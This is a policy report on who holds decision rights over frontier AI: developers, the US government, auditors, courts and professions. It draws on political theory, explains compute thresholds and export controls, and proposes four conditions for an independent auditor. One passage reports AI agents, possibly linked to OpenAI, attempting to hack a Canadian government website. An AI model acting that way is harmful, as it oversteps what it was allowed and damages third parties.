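# Centralised and distributed decisions in AI, and the role of independent auditors

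## Which decisions are at stake, and who holds them

A decision right is the recognised power to settle a matter, such as whether to approve a budget, put a product on sale, or order it off the market. Centralisation is the movement of these rights to fewer bodies, whether companies or public authorities. In late 2026 a small number of companies hold most of the decision rights over the most capable AI systems, and the United States government has begun to take a share. Auditors, research laboratories, professions, courts, US states and cities are separate from both and have some powers of their own. People disagree about what causes decisions to centralise and which of these outside bodies can keep or regain a share of them.

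### The life of an AI system

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, engineers run the model on large amounts of text, images or practice tasks, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Few organisations can pay for the computing power, or compute, that this takes. A system is the model together with the software around it, such as a chat window, filters, or tools for searching the web.

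Release means making a model available, and it comes in degrees. A developer can offer a preview to a few chosen partners, sell access to the public, or publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Six decisions recur in the life of such a system.

| Decision | Who normally decides today | Who else has a say |
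|---|---|---|
| How much compute to spend | The developer's executives and board | Investors, chip and cloud suppliers, governments that license chip exports |
| What to train the model for | The developer's executives and research leads | Large customers, indirectly |
| Which tests to run before release | The developer | Outside testers it invites, government testers by agreement |
| Whether to release, and to whom | The developer | The US government, for some of the most capable models |
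| How a hospital or employer uses the system | The hospital or employer | Professions, courts, regulators, legislatures, the developer through its terms of use |
| Whether to withdraw the system | The developer, if it runs the model on its own servers | Governments by order, each customer for its own use, nobody for copies of open weights |

Companies make the early decisions almost alone. Private firms, not governments, carry out most AI research and development and set its priorities, as Schiff (2026) notes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*. On 30 November 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that he had moved early training of the next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he called the six-week delay proactive,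 not a response to a particular danger. The company also set itself a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This decision concerns internal use, possibly before any customer has seen the model, and outsiders have little means of following it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests of public products reveal a limited amount when a developer runs its riskier systems internally.

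Testing is more open to outsiders, though on the developer's terms. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information. Government testing in the United States also depends on the developer's consent. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

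In practice, the government has had more say over model releases than the written rule gives it. The order expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence, yet OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of holding the open launch it had planned. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch in July. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relayed a CNBC report that officials now dictate which organisations receive early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House calls participation voluntary. CNBC had two unnamed sources, which is thin support for "dictate", and OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, not that it had asked permission for each one. Still,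 a company that changes its launch because officials ask has given up part of the decision, even if no law requires the change. The text of the voluntary framework might clear this up, but in mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the administration had not published it. He calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Developers can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

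Once a system is on sale, the number of decision-makers grows from a handful to many thousands. A hospital's managers decide whether to buy it, for which patients, and whether a doctor must check each result. An employer decides whether software may rank job applicants. The United States has no single federal law governing such uses, as Slaughter and May explain in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), but individual states have passed their own laws, including one in Illinois on AI in employment and recruitment.

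A government can cut off access to a model that businesses rely on, although withdrawal used to look like a purely commercial matter between a developer and its customers. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an episode that Kerry (2026) examines in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*. The research firm Gartner, as cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), judged it the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats as another reversal in a volatile policy.

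### Developers, regulators and outside examiners

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose models as near the limit if they are no more than a year behind the best available. Their definition also includes companies that significantly extend what someone else's frontier model can do, but excludes the much larger group of firms that only build products on top of such models. By this definition, the hospital in the table is not a frontier developer, however heavily it relies on AI.

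A compute regulator is a public body that governs AI through hardware. It may control who can buy chips, set conditions on data centres, or attach duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The US Commerce Department uses export licences to control who can buy chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from getting round the controls by renting time on restricted chips in data centres abroad. Officials can issue such rules without examining any model. The rules influence the decision in the first row of the table, and all the decisions below it depend on that one.

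Evaluators and auditors do different jobs, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. An evaluator tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a developer's systems, practices and safety claims against a standard, using non-public information, and may run tests as part of the job. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help anyone break into a computer network. An evaluator would send the model a thousand such requests, disguised in various ways, and count the refusals. An auditor would want that count too, but would also check things that prompting the model can't reveal, such as whether the version tested was the version on sale, who inside the company saw the failures, and whether the company followed its written policy on what to do next.

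Evaluators can be public or private. The United States has a small public one inside the Commerce Department, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Brundage and colleagues, it and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a body with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, no permanent leader, and no recent publications.

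An independent laboratory is a research organisation that belongs to neither a developer nor a government and chooses its own questions. It may evaluate models without being commissioned to do so. Transluce, a non-developer research group that also does evaluations, wrote publicly in September 2026 about AI agents that had tried to hack a Canadian government website. As quoted by KTVU, the group declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence, but noted that the tactics were like those of agents it had already traced to the company. Such a laboratory can publish what it likes, but it usually cannot see what happens inside the developer.

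### Owners, decision-makers and rules

"AI is too concentrated" can mean that few people own the companies, that few people make the decisions, or that everyone has to follow the same rules. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Take an invented model, Tern, which reads chest X-rays, and suppose that forty hospitals want it.

In one version of the story, two investors own the whole company behind Tern. They have signed contracts that let each of forty hospitals decide, by its own rules, when to switch the model on, for whom, and after what checks. Decisions about using the model are therefore distributed even though ownership is highly concentrated.

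Suppose instead that the company has three million small shareholders, and a committee of five rules on each hospital's request. The committee follows no fixed standard, and it admits one hospital but turns away another just like it. Five people decide which hospitals are admitted, even though ownership is widely spread and the rules are not uniform.

Alternatively, suppose the three million shareholders remain, the committee is abolished, and the national legislature passes one law allowing any hospital to use Tern once the model has misread fewer than 2% of a sample of that hospital's own past scans. Every hospital faces the same rule, but each runs its own check and decides whether to use Tern if it passes.

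Uniform rules differ from central decisions, but the difference can become small. If the law also named the sample, the software, the approved tester and the date, and required hospitals to adopt any model that passed, the hospitals would have nothing left to decide. Whoever wrote the law would have made one decision for all forty of them. In the 1830s, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville drew a related distinction between centralising a country's general laws and centralising the management of its local affairs.

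Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 shows that a company can be widely owned but narrowly controlled. Members of the public can buy Class A shares with one vote each, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that those shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A single special share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to an entity whose members are the seven co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so if a simple majority decides, four of them are enough. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) observes that no one else can outvote the founders. A separate trust elects and removes a majority of the board, and the founders can vote on the remaining seats, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders do not vote on whether to release a model, only on who supervises the people who decide, and two small groups, the trust and the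 founders, control that choice.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is the nearest case of common rules with separate decision-makers. Its signatories, which include Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the same four layers of control, but each company builds its own version. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) lists the layers: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to verify them, a third-party auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The White House has since announced a date of 31 December 2026 for having an external auditor in place and a target of 31 January 2027 for the first committee review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so the companies' controls may be much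 less uniform in practice.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one complaint can leave the others unresolved. A court could increase the number of owners by breaking a large developer into five companies. But if all five needed the same official's agreement before a launch, the number of people able to stop a release would not rise much.

### Four levels

Whether a decision is centralised also depends on the level of organisation one considers. Schiff treats centralisation as a question for every level, from the staffing of a single firm to the design of an international agency.

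A company might choose between putting an ethicist on each product team and having one central team of auditors (Schiff's example), or between letting a safety group stop a launch and letting the chief executive overrule that group. Across an industry, the choice concerns how many companies can train a frontier model and whether they act separately or by agreement.

Within a country, national and local governments compete for authority over AI. Legislators in 46 American states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026, by Slaughter and May's count, while President Trump has tried by executive order to limit what states may enact. Pre-emption, the legal term for national law displacing state or local law, can be partial. Lau and colleagues report that one draft bill in Congress would displace only state AI laws that are less strict than the national one. Power can also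 move towards the centre within a national government. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Countries can also depend on another government for access to AI. The European Union has gone further than the United States in setting uniform rules for its own market, through an AI Act that binds all its member states. The Act gives Europeans a say over how companies sell and use AI there, but it does not give them access to a frontier model that Washington withholds. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes how the Trump administration blocked allies from the most powerful models and kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted the June restrictions. Those restrictions moved a decision about customers from a company to the US government, and left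 hospitals, banks and ministries abroad waiting on a department in which they have no say.

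## Why political thinkers valued bodies between the citizen and the state

An intermediate body is an association, profession, court, local authority or firm that stands between individuals and the central power and can decide some matters itself. Examples include a hospital that sets its own rules for an AI model and an auditor that can withhold its approval. Political writers have disagreed since the seventeenth century over whether such bodies protect a country or divide it, and much of today's debate about outside oversight of AI companies repeats that disagreement.

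### Hobbes against divided power

Thomas Hobbes had the English civil wars in mind when he wrote *Leviathan* (1651). In its second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, he listed the diseases that kill a state, including a great number of corporations. He called these "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater", like worms in a man's entrails.

Hobbes's reasoning is clearest where he discusses church and crown. A church that may declare what is sin can in effect declare what is law, as the crown does. When the two disagree, subjects have two masters and cannot obey both, which puts the state in great danger of civil war. Hobbes thought that placing a judge above the sovereign would not solve this, because the judge would become the new sovereign and would need a judge in turn, without end. The same regress arises today when people ask who will audit the auditors.

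Hobbes accepted associations as long as the sovereign could overrule them. In an earlier chapter, he let towns, universities, churches and trading companies govern their members within limits set by the sovereign. A member with a grievance takes it to the sovereign's judges, because no subordinate body should judge its own cause. Hobbes also counted private monopolies among the diseases of a commonwealth, so his argument does not protect large companies.

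### Montesquieu and Madison on checks

A century later the Baron de Montesquieu, a French magistrate, saw the opposite danger in a ruler with nothing between himself and his subjects. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued that monarchies and despotisms both have a single ruler, but a monarch governs by fixed laws and through intermediate powers such as the nobility. Without those powers, only "the momentary and capricious will of a single person" remains. He warned that a monarchy that abolished the privileges of the lords, clergy and cities would become either a popular state or a despotism.

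Montesquieu recognised that these bodies had faults. He thought the nobles were ignorant and lazy, so he wanted judges to look after the laws. He considered church power dangerous in a republic but valuable in Spain and Portugal, where nothing else restrained the king. On this view, a body may be worth keeping as a check even if it is bad at its own job. He was not neutral, having inherited his judicial office from an uncle.

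The American founders wanted checks without hereditary ranks. James Madison set out a method in *The Federalist 51* in February 1788 (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay). Madison wrote that each department of government needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for pay. If the legislature controls a judge's salary, the judge is independent in name only. The people in each department also need the legal means to resist the others and, because "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," a personal motive to do so.

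Madison allowed exceptions to these rules where he thought them safe. He accepted that other branches could appoint judges, because choosing judges takes special knowledge and a judge with permanent tenure soon stops feeling dependent on whoever made the appointment. He also doubted that an absolute veto would protect a weak office, since its holder might be afraid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. He suggested giving the weaker office an ally inside the stronger one.

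Madison wrote about using rival interests to keep the departments of government in check, and remarked that people do the same in private affairs. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, extend the idea to AI companies. They focus on contestability, the ability of outsiders to challenge a decision and get a response. Companies' own consultations seldom provide it. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, but in such exercises the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor say real contestability requires three things: outsiders who can organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. Madison's essay has no counterpart to the third, which matters a great deal with companies because outsiders can see so little of what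 happens inside them.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks among all four. But Madison's mechanism relies on officeholders with ambitions and posts to defend, so it fits the executives who train and release an AI system better than the system itself.

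### Tocqueville on how power moves to the centre

Alexis de Tocqueville toured the United States in 1831 and 1832 and wanted to know why a society without an aristocracy had stayed free. Part of his answer, in *Democracy in America*, was a distinction between central government, where one authority directs what concerns the whole nation, and central administration, where one authority also directs what concerns only a part, such as the business of a town. France under Louis XIV had an extremely centralised government, but its administration was much less centralised than that of France in the 1830s.

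Tocqueville favoured central government. He could not imagine a secure nation without it, and he blamed the weakness of the German empire on members that refused to cooperate even on common concerns. But he objected to central administration, and he saw in New England how a country could have central government without it. State legislatures there wrote laws in minute detail, but town officers carried them out. A New England town had nineteen such officers, mostly independent of one another, whereas a French commune had its mayor.

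Nobody above the town could dismiss an elected officer, so the courts had to enforce the law. If a town tried to escape a tax by not appointing assessors, a court fined it heavily and the sheriff collected the money from the inhabitants. The courts could do nothing about an officer who obeyed the letter of the law without energy or skill. Only the voters could remove him, at the next annual election.

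Tocqueville admitted that local administration in America had drawbacks. Americans often abandoned useful projects that needed steady attention, and the country lacked common regulations that a French visitor would have taken for granted. He doubted that a central administration would do better among people as well informed as the Americans, because no central power, however skilful, can "embrace all the details of the existence of a great nation". But he said he would prefer local administration even if it were less efficient, because people who leave their village, street and church to a distant authority lose interest in them, and eventually wait for help even when they are in danger themselves.

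Tocqueville begins his explanation of why functions move to the centre with equality, by which he means the absence of fixed ranks. People who are much alike see no reason for rules to differ from place to place, so a uniform law seems fair to them. They are too busy with private life for public business, and they fear disorder because it threatens their property. They would also rather obey the state than a neighbour, because the state stands above everyone and arouses no envy. Officials also favour uniform rules, which spare them from looking into each case.

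Each transfer of work from private bodies to the state can look like an improvement. Tocqueville observed that European governments had become quicker, more orderly and cheaper to run while they took over charity and schooling. Charitable people had founded savings banks for the poor, and in some countries the state had since taken their place. Governments took the clergy's property and paid them salaries instead, which turned many of them into servants of the state. Some kinds of association could not form until officials had approved their rules. Tocqueville predicted that a government with a general right to license associations would soon claim a right to manage them, on the grounds that someone must make sure they keep to the rules.

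Tocqueville thought the words "despotism" and "tyranny" too harsh for the power he imagined, which is "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It meets people's needs, arranges their affairs and keeps them in permanent childhood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but its many small rules constantly hold people back from acting. Elections do not end this dependence, because citizens leave it only long enough to choose their next master. Tocqueville worried more about freedom in small matters than in great ones, because people who never decide anything for themselves are unlikely to choose well when they vote. Still, he much preferred an elected guardian to one that answers to nobody, which he considered the worst form of all. AI companies answer to no electorate, though they hold only a small part of the powers he had in mind.

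Under the old aristocracy, many officials owed their positions to birth, so the king could not appoint or dismiss them at will. Tocqueville looked for substitutes that would not require bringing the aristocracy back, and found them in elected local officers, courts, a free press and associations. He reasoned that tyranny would grow along with equality unless citizens learned to act together as each of them became weaker. He argued that a commercial, political or scientific association can have the wealth and standing that a great lord once had, and that a government cannot quietly get rid of it. When such an association defends its own rights, it helps to protect everyone else's, even if its members are not public-spirited.

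Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political writer, put more weight on the interests of rulers. In *On Power* (1945) he argued that kings needed soldiers and taxes, and that nobles stood between them and the people who could supply both. Kings therefore sided with commoners against the nobles, protecting them from their lords and gaining taxpayers in return. Once the lords had lost their power, nothing stood between the subject and the state. Jouvenel thought later governments, including revolutionary ones, had used the same strategy.

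On this account, central power grows by freeing people from smaller powers. Because the freedom is often real, the process is hard to resist and the theory is hard to test. The same story fits a king who frees serfs for their own sake and one who wants them for his army. But the theory does show a danger in Hobbes's rule that a wronged member of a body should appeal to the sovereign, because every justified appeal gives the sovereign a reason to take over more of the body's affairs.

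### Knowledge that the centre lacks

The arguments so far have mostly been about liberty, but Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, made one that would hold even if the central authority were entirely benevolent. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) points out that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a machine that stands idle this week or a ship with room in its hold. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly, and the statistics that reach a planner leave it out. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the person on the spot. That person also needs some information about the wider economy, which prices provide. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

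However, prices convey only some kinds of knowledge. A hospital may learn from a high price that an AI model is in demand, but not how well the model reads scans of the hospital's own patients.

Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist, studied groups that put local knowledge to use without relying on prices or a central planner. Her cases were shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. The standard view, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin called the tragedy of the commons, was that each user would take too much until the resource collapsed, unless the state took charge or someone privatised it. *When Decentralization Fails*, a Cosmos Institute essay that applies Ostrom's work to AI, explains that she found many communities failed to govern their resource. In those that succeeded, some of them for centuries, the users made the rules and watched one another as they worked.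 They also had several overlapping ways to catch and punish violations, so rule-breaking did not become general when one of them failed.

Ostrom is closely associated with polycentric governance, in which several bodies with limited, overlapping powers govern the same field. She used the term "nested enterprises" for small bodies that work inside larger ones, which handle only what the small ones cannot.

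Farmers in eastern Spain have managed shared water in this way for close to a thousand years. On each canal around Valencia, an association of irrigators divides the water and monitors its own members. If a farmer opens his gate before his turn, the neighbour waiting for the water notices that it has not come, so no inspector is needed. Disputes that one canal cannot settle go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, the water court. According to the Cosmos Institute, the court has met at the cathedral's Apostles' Door every Thursday morning for at least five hundred years. The irrigators elect farmers as judges, and the judge from the canal in question steps aside. The associations run the canals, and the court upholds the basic rules that allow them to do so.

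The Cosmos Institute would divide decisions about AI along similar lines. Professions and other specialised bodies would govern how AI is used, while states would handle matters such as the theft of model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The comparison with farmers who share a canal is weaker for the development of AI than for its use. Each farmer can see the canal and gets less water if a neighbour cheats. A doctor can see what a model does to her patients, but not how it was trained.

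### When the smaller body is the oppressor

Madison would have distrusted a small self-governing community more than a large republic. In a small place, one group can easily form a majority and mistreat everyone else, and Madison expected this to happen in Rhode Island if it left the union. A large country contains so many interests and sects that an unjust majority is harder to assemble. His case for dividing power therefore does not imply that the smallest unit should make the final decision.

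American history supports him. Tocqueville wrote that Americans had "never known the mutual relation of master and inferior" when about two million people in the country were enslaved. He discusses slavery at length elsewhere in the book, but the slip is serious in an argument for local independence, because self-government in the southern states protected slavery. Jouvenel's suspicion of central rulers who arrive as liberators looks much less wise from the position of the enslaved.

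Private bodies can also exclude outsiders for profit. Hobbes described how merchants who could each trade alone instead formed a company with the sole right to trade with some foreign country, which shut out all other merchants. The members called this good order in trade, but Hobbes called it a double monopoly because the company was both the only buyer at home of goods for export and the only seller there of the imports. It could therefore pay producers little and charge customers a lot.

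Professions that judge AI tools face a similar temptation. A reader's comment on the Cosmos Institute essay contrasts them with Ostrom's communities, which both consume a resource and want to preserve it. Taxi drivers who assess a driverless car may call it unsafe when they mean that it will take their jobs. The comment gives no evidence of how often this happens, but the conflict of interest is clear. The drivers may still be right about safety, since the people who stand to lose most from a tool may also know best where it fails. A sensible response is to make these professions publish reasons that others can check, and to let outsiders harmed by their decisions appeal to a court.

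### The communal alternative

Some opponents of central power want to give authority to whole communities. They have little faith in professions, companies and associations, which they see as hierarchies too. The Cosmos Institute traces this tradition from nineteenth-century anarchists to three twentieth-century writers and judges that it fails, but the tradition has a stronger case than the institute allows.

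Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, distinguished tools that one person can understand, maintain and operate from large systems that people must adapt to. He called the tools democratic technics and the systems authoritarian technics. His earliest example of an authoritarian system was the organised workforce that built the pyramids. If a technology cannot work without central direction, it will still need that direction under a new owner.

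Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born Catholic priest, added the idea of a radical monopoly, in which a tool changes its surroundings until people cannot manage without it. Cars spread a city out until its residents can no longer walk to work. Breaking up a carmaker in court would not make the city walkable again. Illich calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, to travel 7,500 miles, or less than five miles an hour. He proposed limiting all vehicles to 15 miles an hour so that cars would not displace bicycles.

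Murray Bookchin, an American social theorist, proposed that citizens' assemblies in each municipality decide by direct vote, and that municipalities federate for larger tasks while keeping the final say. Similar ideas now appear in work on AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute paid data workers in Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany to document their own conditions, reasoning that they know things about the work that university researchers do not. Hayek held a similar view of local knowledge, though his politics were different.

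The Cosmos Institute objects that it is unclear who counts as the community, and who would fund the shared computers and enforce the shared standards. It adds that small local models might never produce something like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. It also doubts that the people who attend public assemblies are typical of those affected. This last criticism is a good one. Bookchin's answer is delegates whom an assembly can instruct and recall, but they do not help if only activists attend. Medical associations have a similar problem, since their committees also consist of the people who turn up.

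The institute concedes that no number of nested bodies will end the concentration of frontier AI development in a handful of companies, which was the point that mattered most to Mumford and Illich. It hopes that many demanding customers and professions will restrain those companies anyway. Illich gives a reason to doubt this. A hospital may keep its legal right to reject a model, but that right becomes less useful each year as the hospital rebuilds its records, staffing and training around the model. Illich's remedy, a cap on the technology itself, would deprive people of real benefits, but his concern still applies even if one rejects the cap.

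### Four conditions for an independent body

The following list is this report's synthesis, and none of these writers drew it up. It gives four conditions an intermediate body must meet to decide anything against the wishes of a stronger party. The conditions test only for independence, so a selfish guild could meet all four, and any body that met them would be the kind Hobbes feared.

1. Its own income. Madison's judges and Tocqueville's salaried clergy both show what happens when the stronger party controls the money. An auditor whose fee comes from the company it examines starts with this problem.

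2. Its own appointments. The party under scrutiny should not choose the body's members or be able to remove them. If outsiders must make the appointments, secure tenure can repair much of the damage, as Madison saw with judges.

3. Its own knowledge. The body must be able to find things out for itself, as the irrigators do at the canal. If it depends on what a company chooses to disclose, the company can steer its conclusions without ever giving it an order.

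4. The power to refuse. The body must be able to say no with practical effect, and the stronger party must not be able to set the refusal aside whenever it likes. The law can grant this power, but the body also needs a workable alternative to whatever it refuses, or else, like the resident of Illich's city, it is free to walk and has nowhere within walking distance to go.

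## How the need for computing power concentrates development and control

Training a frontier AI model takes so much computing power that very few organisations can afford it, which keeps development in a few companies. A hospital or foreign government that cannot train its own model can refuse one more easily if it has an alternative. Training happens in large data centres, using scarce chips that a government can find, count and withhold.

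### Why few companies train frontier models

Training a model costs the same however many people go on to use it. Economists call this a fixed cost. Each use then adds a cost of its own, mostly for chips and electricity. If F is the fixed cost of training, q the number of units sold and c the cost of serving one unit, the average cost of a unit is

F/q + c

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving one customer for a month costs $1. A company that sells a billion months of service spends $2 on each, including $1 for training. A company that sells 100 million spends $11 on each, because it spreads the same training cost over a tenth as many sales. If the larger company charges $3, it makes a profit of $1 billion, but the smaller one would lose $8 on every sale at that price.

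The formula also gives a rough idea of how many companies a market can support. If customers want a billion units, one company can supply them at a cost of $2 each. Two companies with equal shares would have costs of $3 a unit, and ten would have costs of $11. But if demand grew to ten billion units, ten companies could each produce at $2. The number of companies depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market, so growing demand would make room for more developers if training costs stayed the same. So far, those costs have risen with each generation of models, and a developer has to recover them before a better model appears.

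Size is less of an advantage when serving customers is expensive. If the serving cost c is $10 a unit instead of $1, the two companies' total costs are $11 and $20 a unit, so the smaller company pays less than twice as much per unit as the larger one, down from more than five times as much. This can happen in practice, because models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer are costly to serve. A newcomer can also avoid most of the fixed cost F by building on an open-weight model that someone else paid to train.

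The amount of hardware used for AI has grown quickly. In 2024 Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models. Later that year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running 100,000 at one site in Memphis, and it then doubled that number. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records showing that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for the Chinese company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If each chip costs $30,000, Alibaba's share alone comes to more than $2 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

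In his blog essay *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, agrees that the way to make AI more capable is to use more computing power, data and electricity, and that systems are therefore getting bigger. He worries that the few who can afford them will keep all the value, and he calls concentration a possible "default path". But he denies that scale determines the social or economic outcome. He argues that people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy, and he sees no need to restrict advanced AI to the government and a few laboratories.

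Barak is right that F/q + c does not determine who may use a model, on what terms, or who collects the profit. Tern, the invented X-ray model, had only two owners, yet each hospital set its own rules for it. Barak's historical example is less encouraging. The Californian hobbyists of the 1970s disliked IBM's mainframes and wanted computers to free people from large organisations. They succeeded because small, cheap machines became possible, and Barak says that AI is moving in the opposite direction. He wants developers to design the technology to distribute power, but he does not explain how they would do it, or why a company that gains from concentration would try.

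Barak, who works on AI safety, warns against the argument that AI is so dangerous that a government or a careful company must control it. He argues that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. There were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy years, but he thinks giving up freedoms to counter them was still a bad trade. He also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. Governing AI through computing power is a good test of that doubt, because it depends on a few central points of control.

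### Why the same facts suit a regulator

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) set out what is now the standard argument for regulating hardware. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre, which draws so much power that it is hard to hide. Officials can measure computing power and check what a company reports about it. Suppliers can also withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold once copies exist.

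The supply chain is also concentrated. A small number of companies dominate chip design and manufacturing, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. A government with influence over a few such firms can affect every developer that depends on them without dealing with each developer directly.

According to Sastry and colleagues, these features can enable governments to see who is developing and using advanced AI, influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom", and enforce rules against reckless or malicious development and use. The second ability covers much of what this report means by decision rights over AI. A government could use the first without the other two.

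Regulating AI through computing power gives officials a reason to tolerate concentration in industry, since three chip suppliers are easier to supervise than three hundred. Unlike the kings Jouvenel described, who gained power by weakening the nobles, a compute regulator has more to gain from keeping the companies it supervises few and cooperative.

### Training thresholds and reporting duties

A training threshold attaches legal duties to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

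training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, engineers count only those.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

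| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above the EU threshold | Above the state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The model in the middle row uses about as much compute as the largest Llama 3.1 model, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its compute is more than three times the European threshold but only 36% of the American one.

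A developer whose model is over the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model for severe risks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. EU legislators, rather than developers, now decide whether these models are tested for severe risks, and the Commission decides which borderline models count. Developers still largely choose how to run the tests.

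Reporting duties give governments information about AI development, and control over decisions may follow. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting has since returned through chip export rules, which require exporters to send the Commerce Department monthly details of some shipments. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will also have to disclose the chips they import and the power they use. Malaysian officials could use these records to check American accounts of what is happening in Malaysia, so reporting to several governments can spread knowledge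 instead of concentrating it.

### Export controls and rented chips

Export controls take the choice of foreign customers away from chip sellers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has progressively expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). By late 2026, exporters needed a licence to send the most capable chips to about 40 countries, or to send them anywhere for a company headquartered in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

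Chinese companies could still rent computing power by sending instructions over the internet to chips in someone else's data centre, so that no hardware crossed a border. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank among the ten largest importers of AI chips while data centres there served Chinese customers. A rule of October 2023 had banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether renting out the chips counted.

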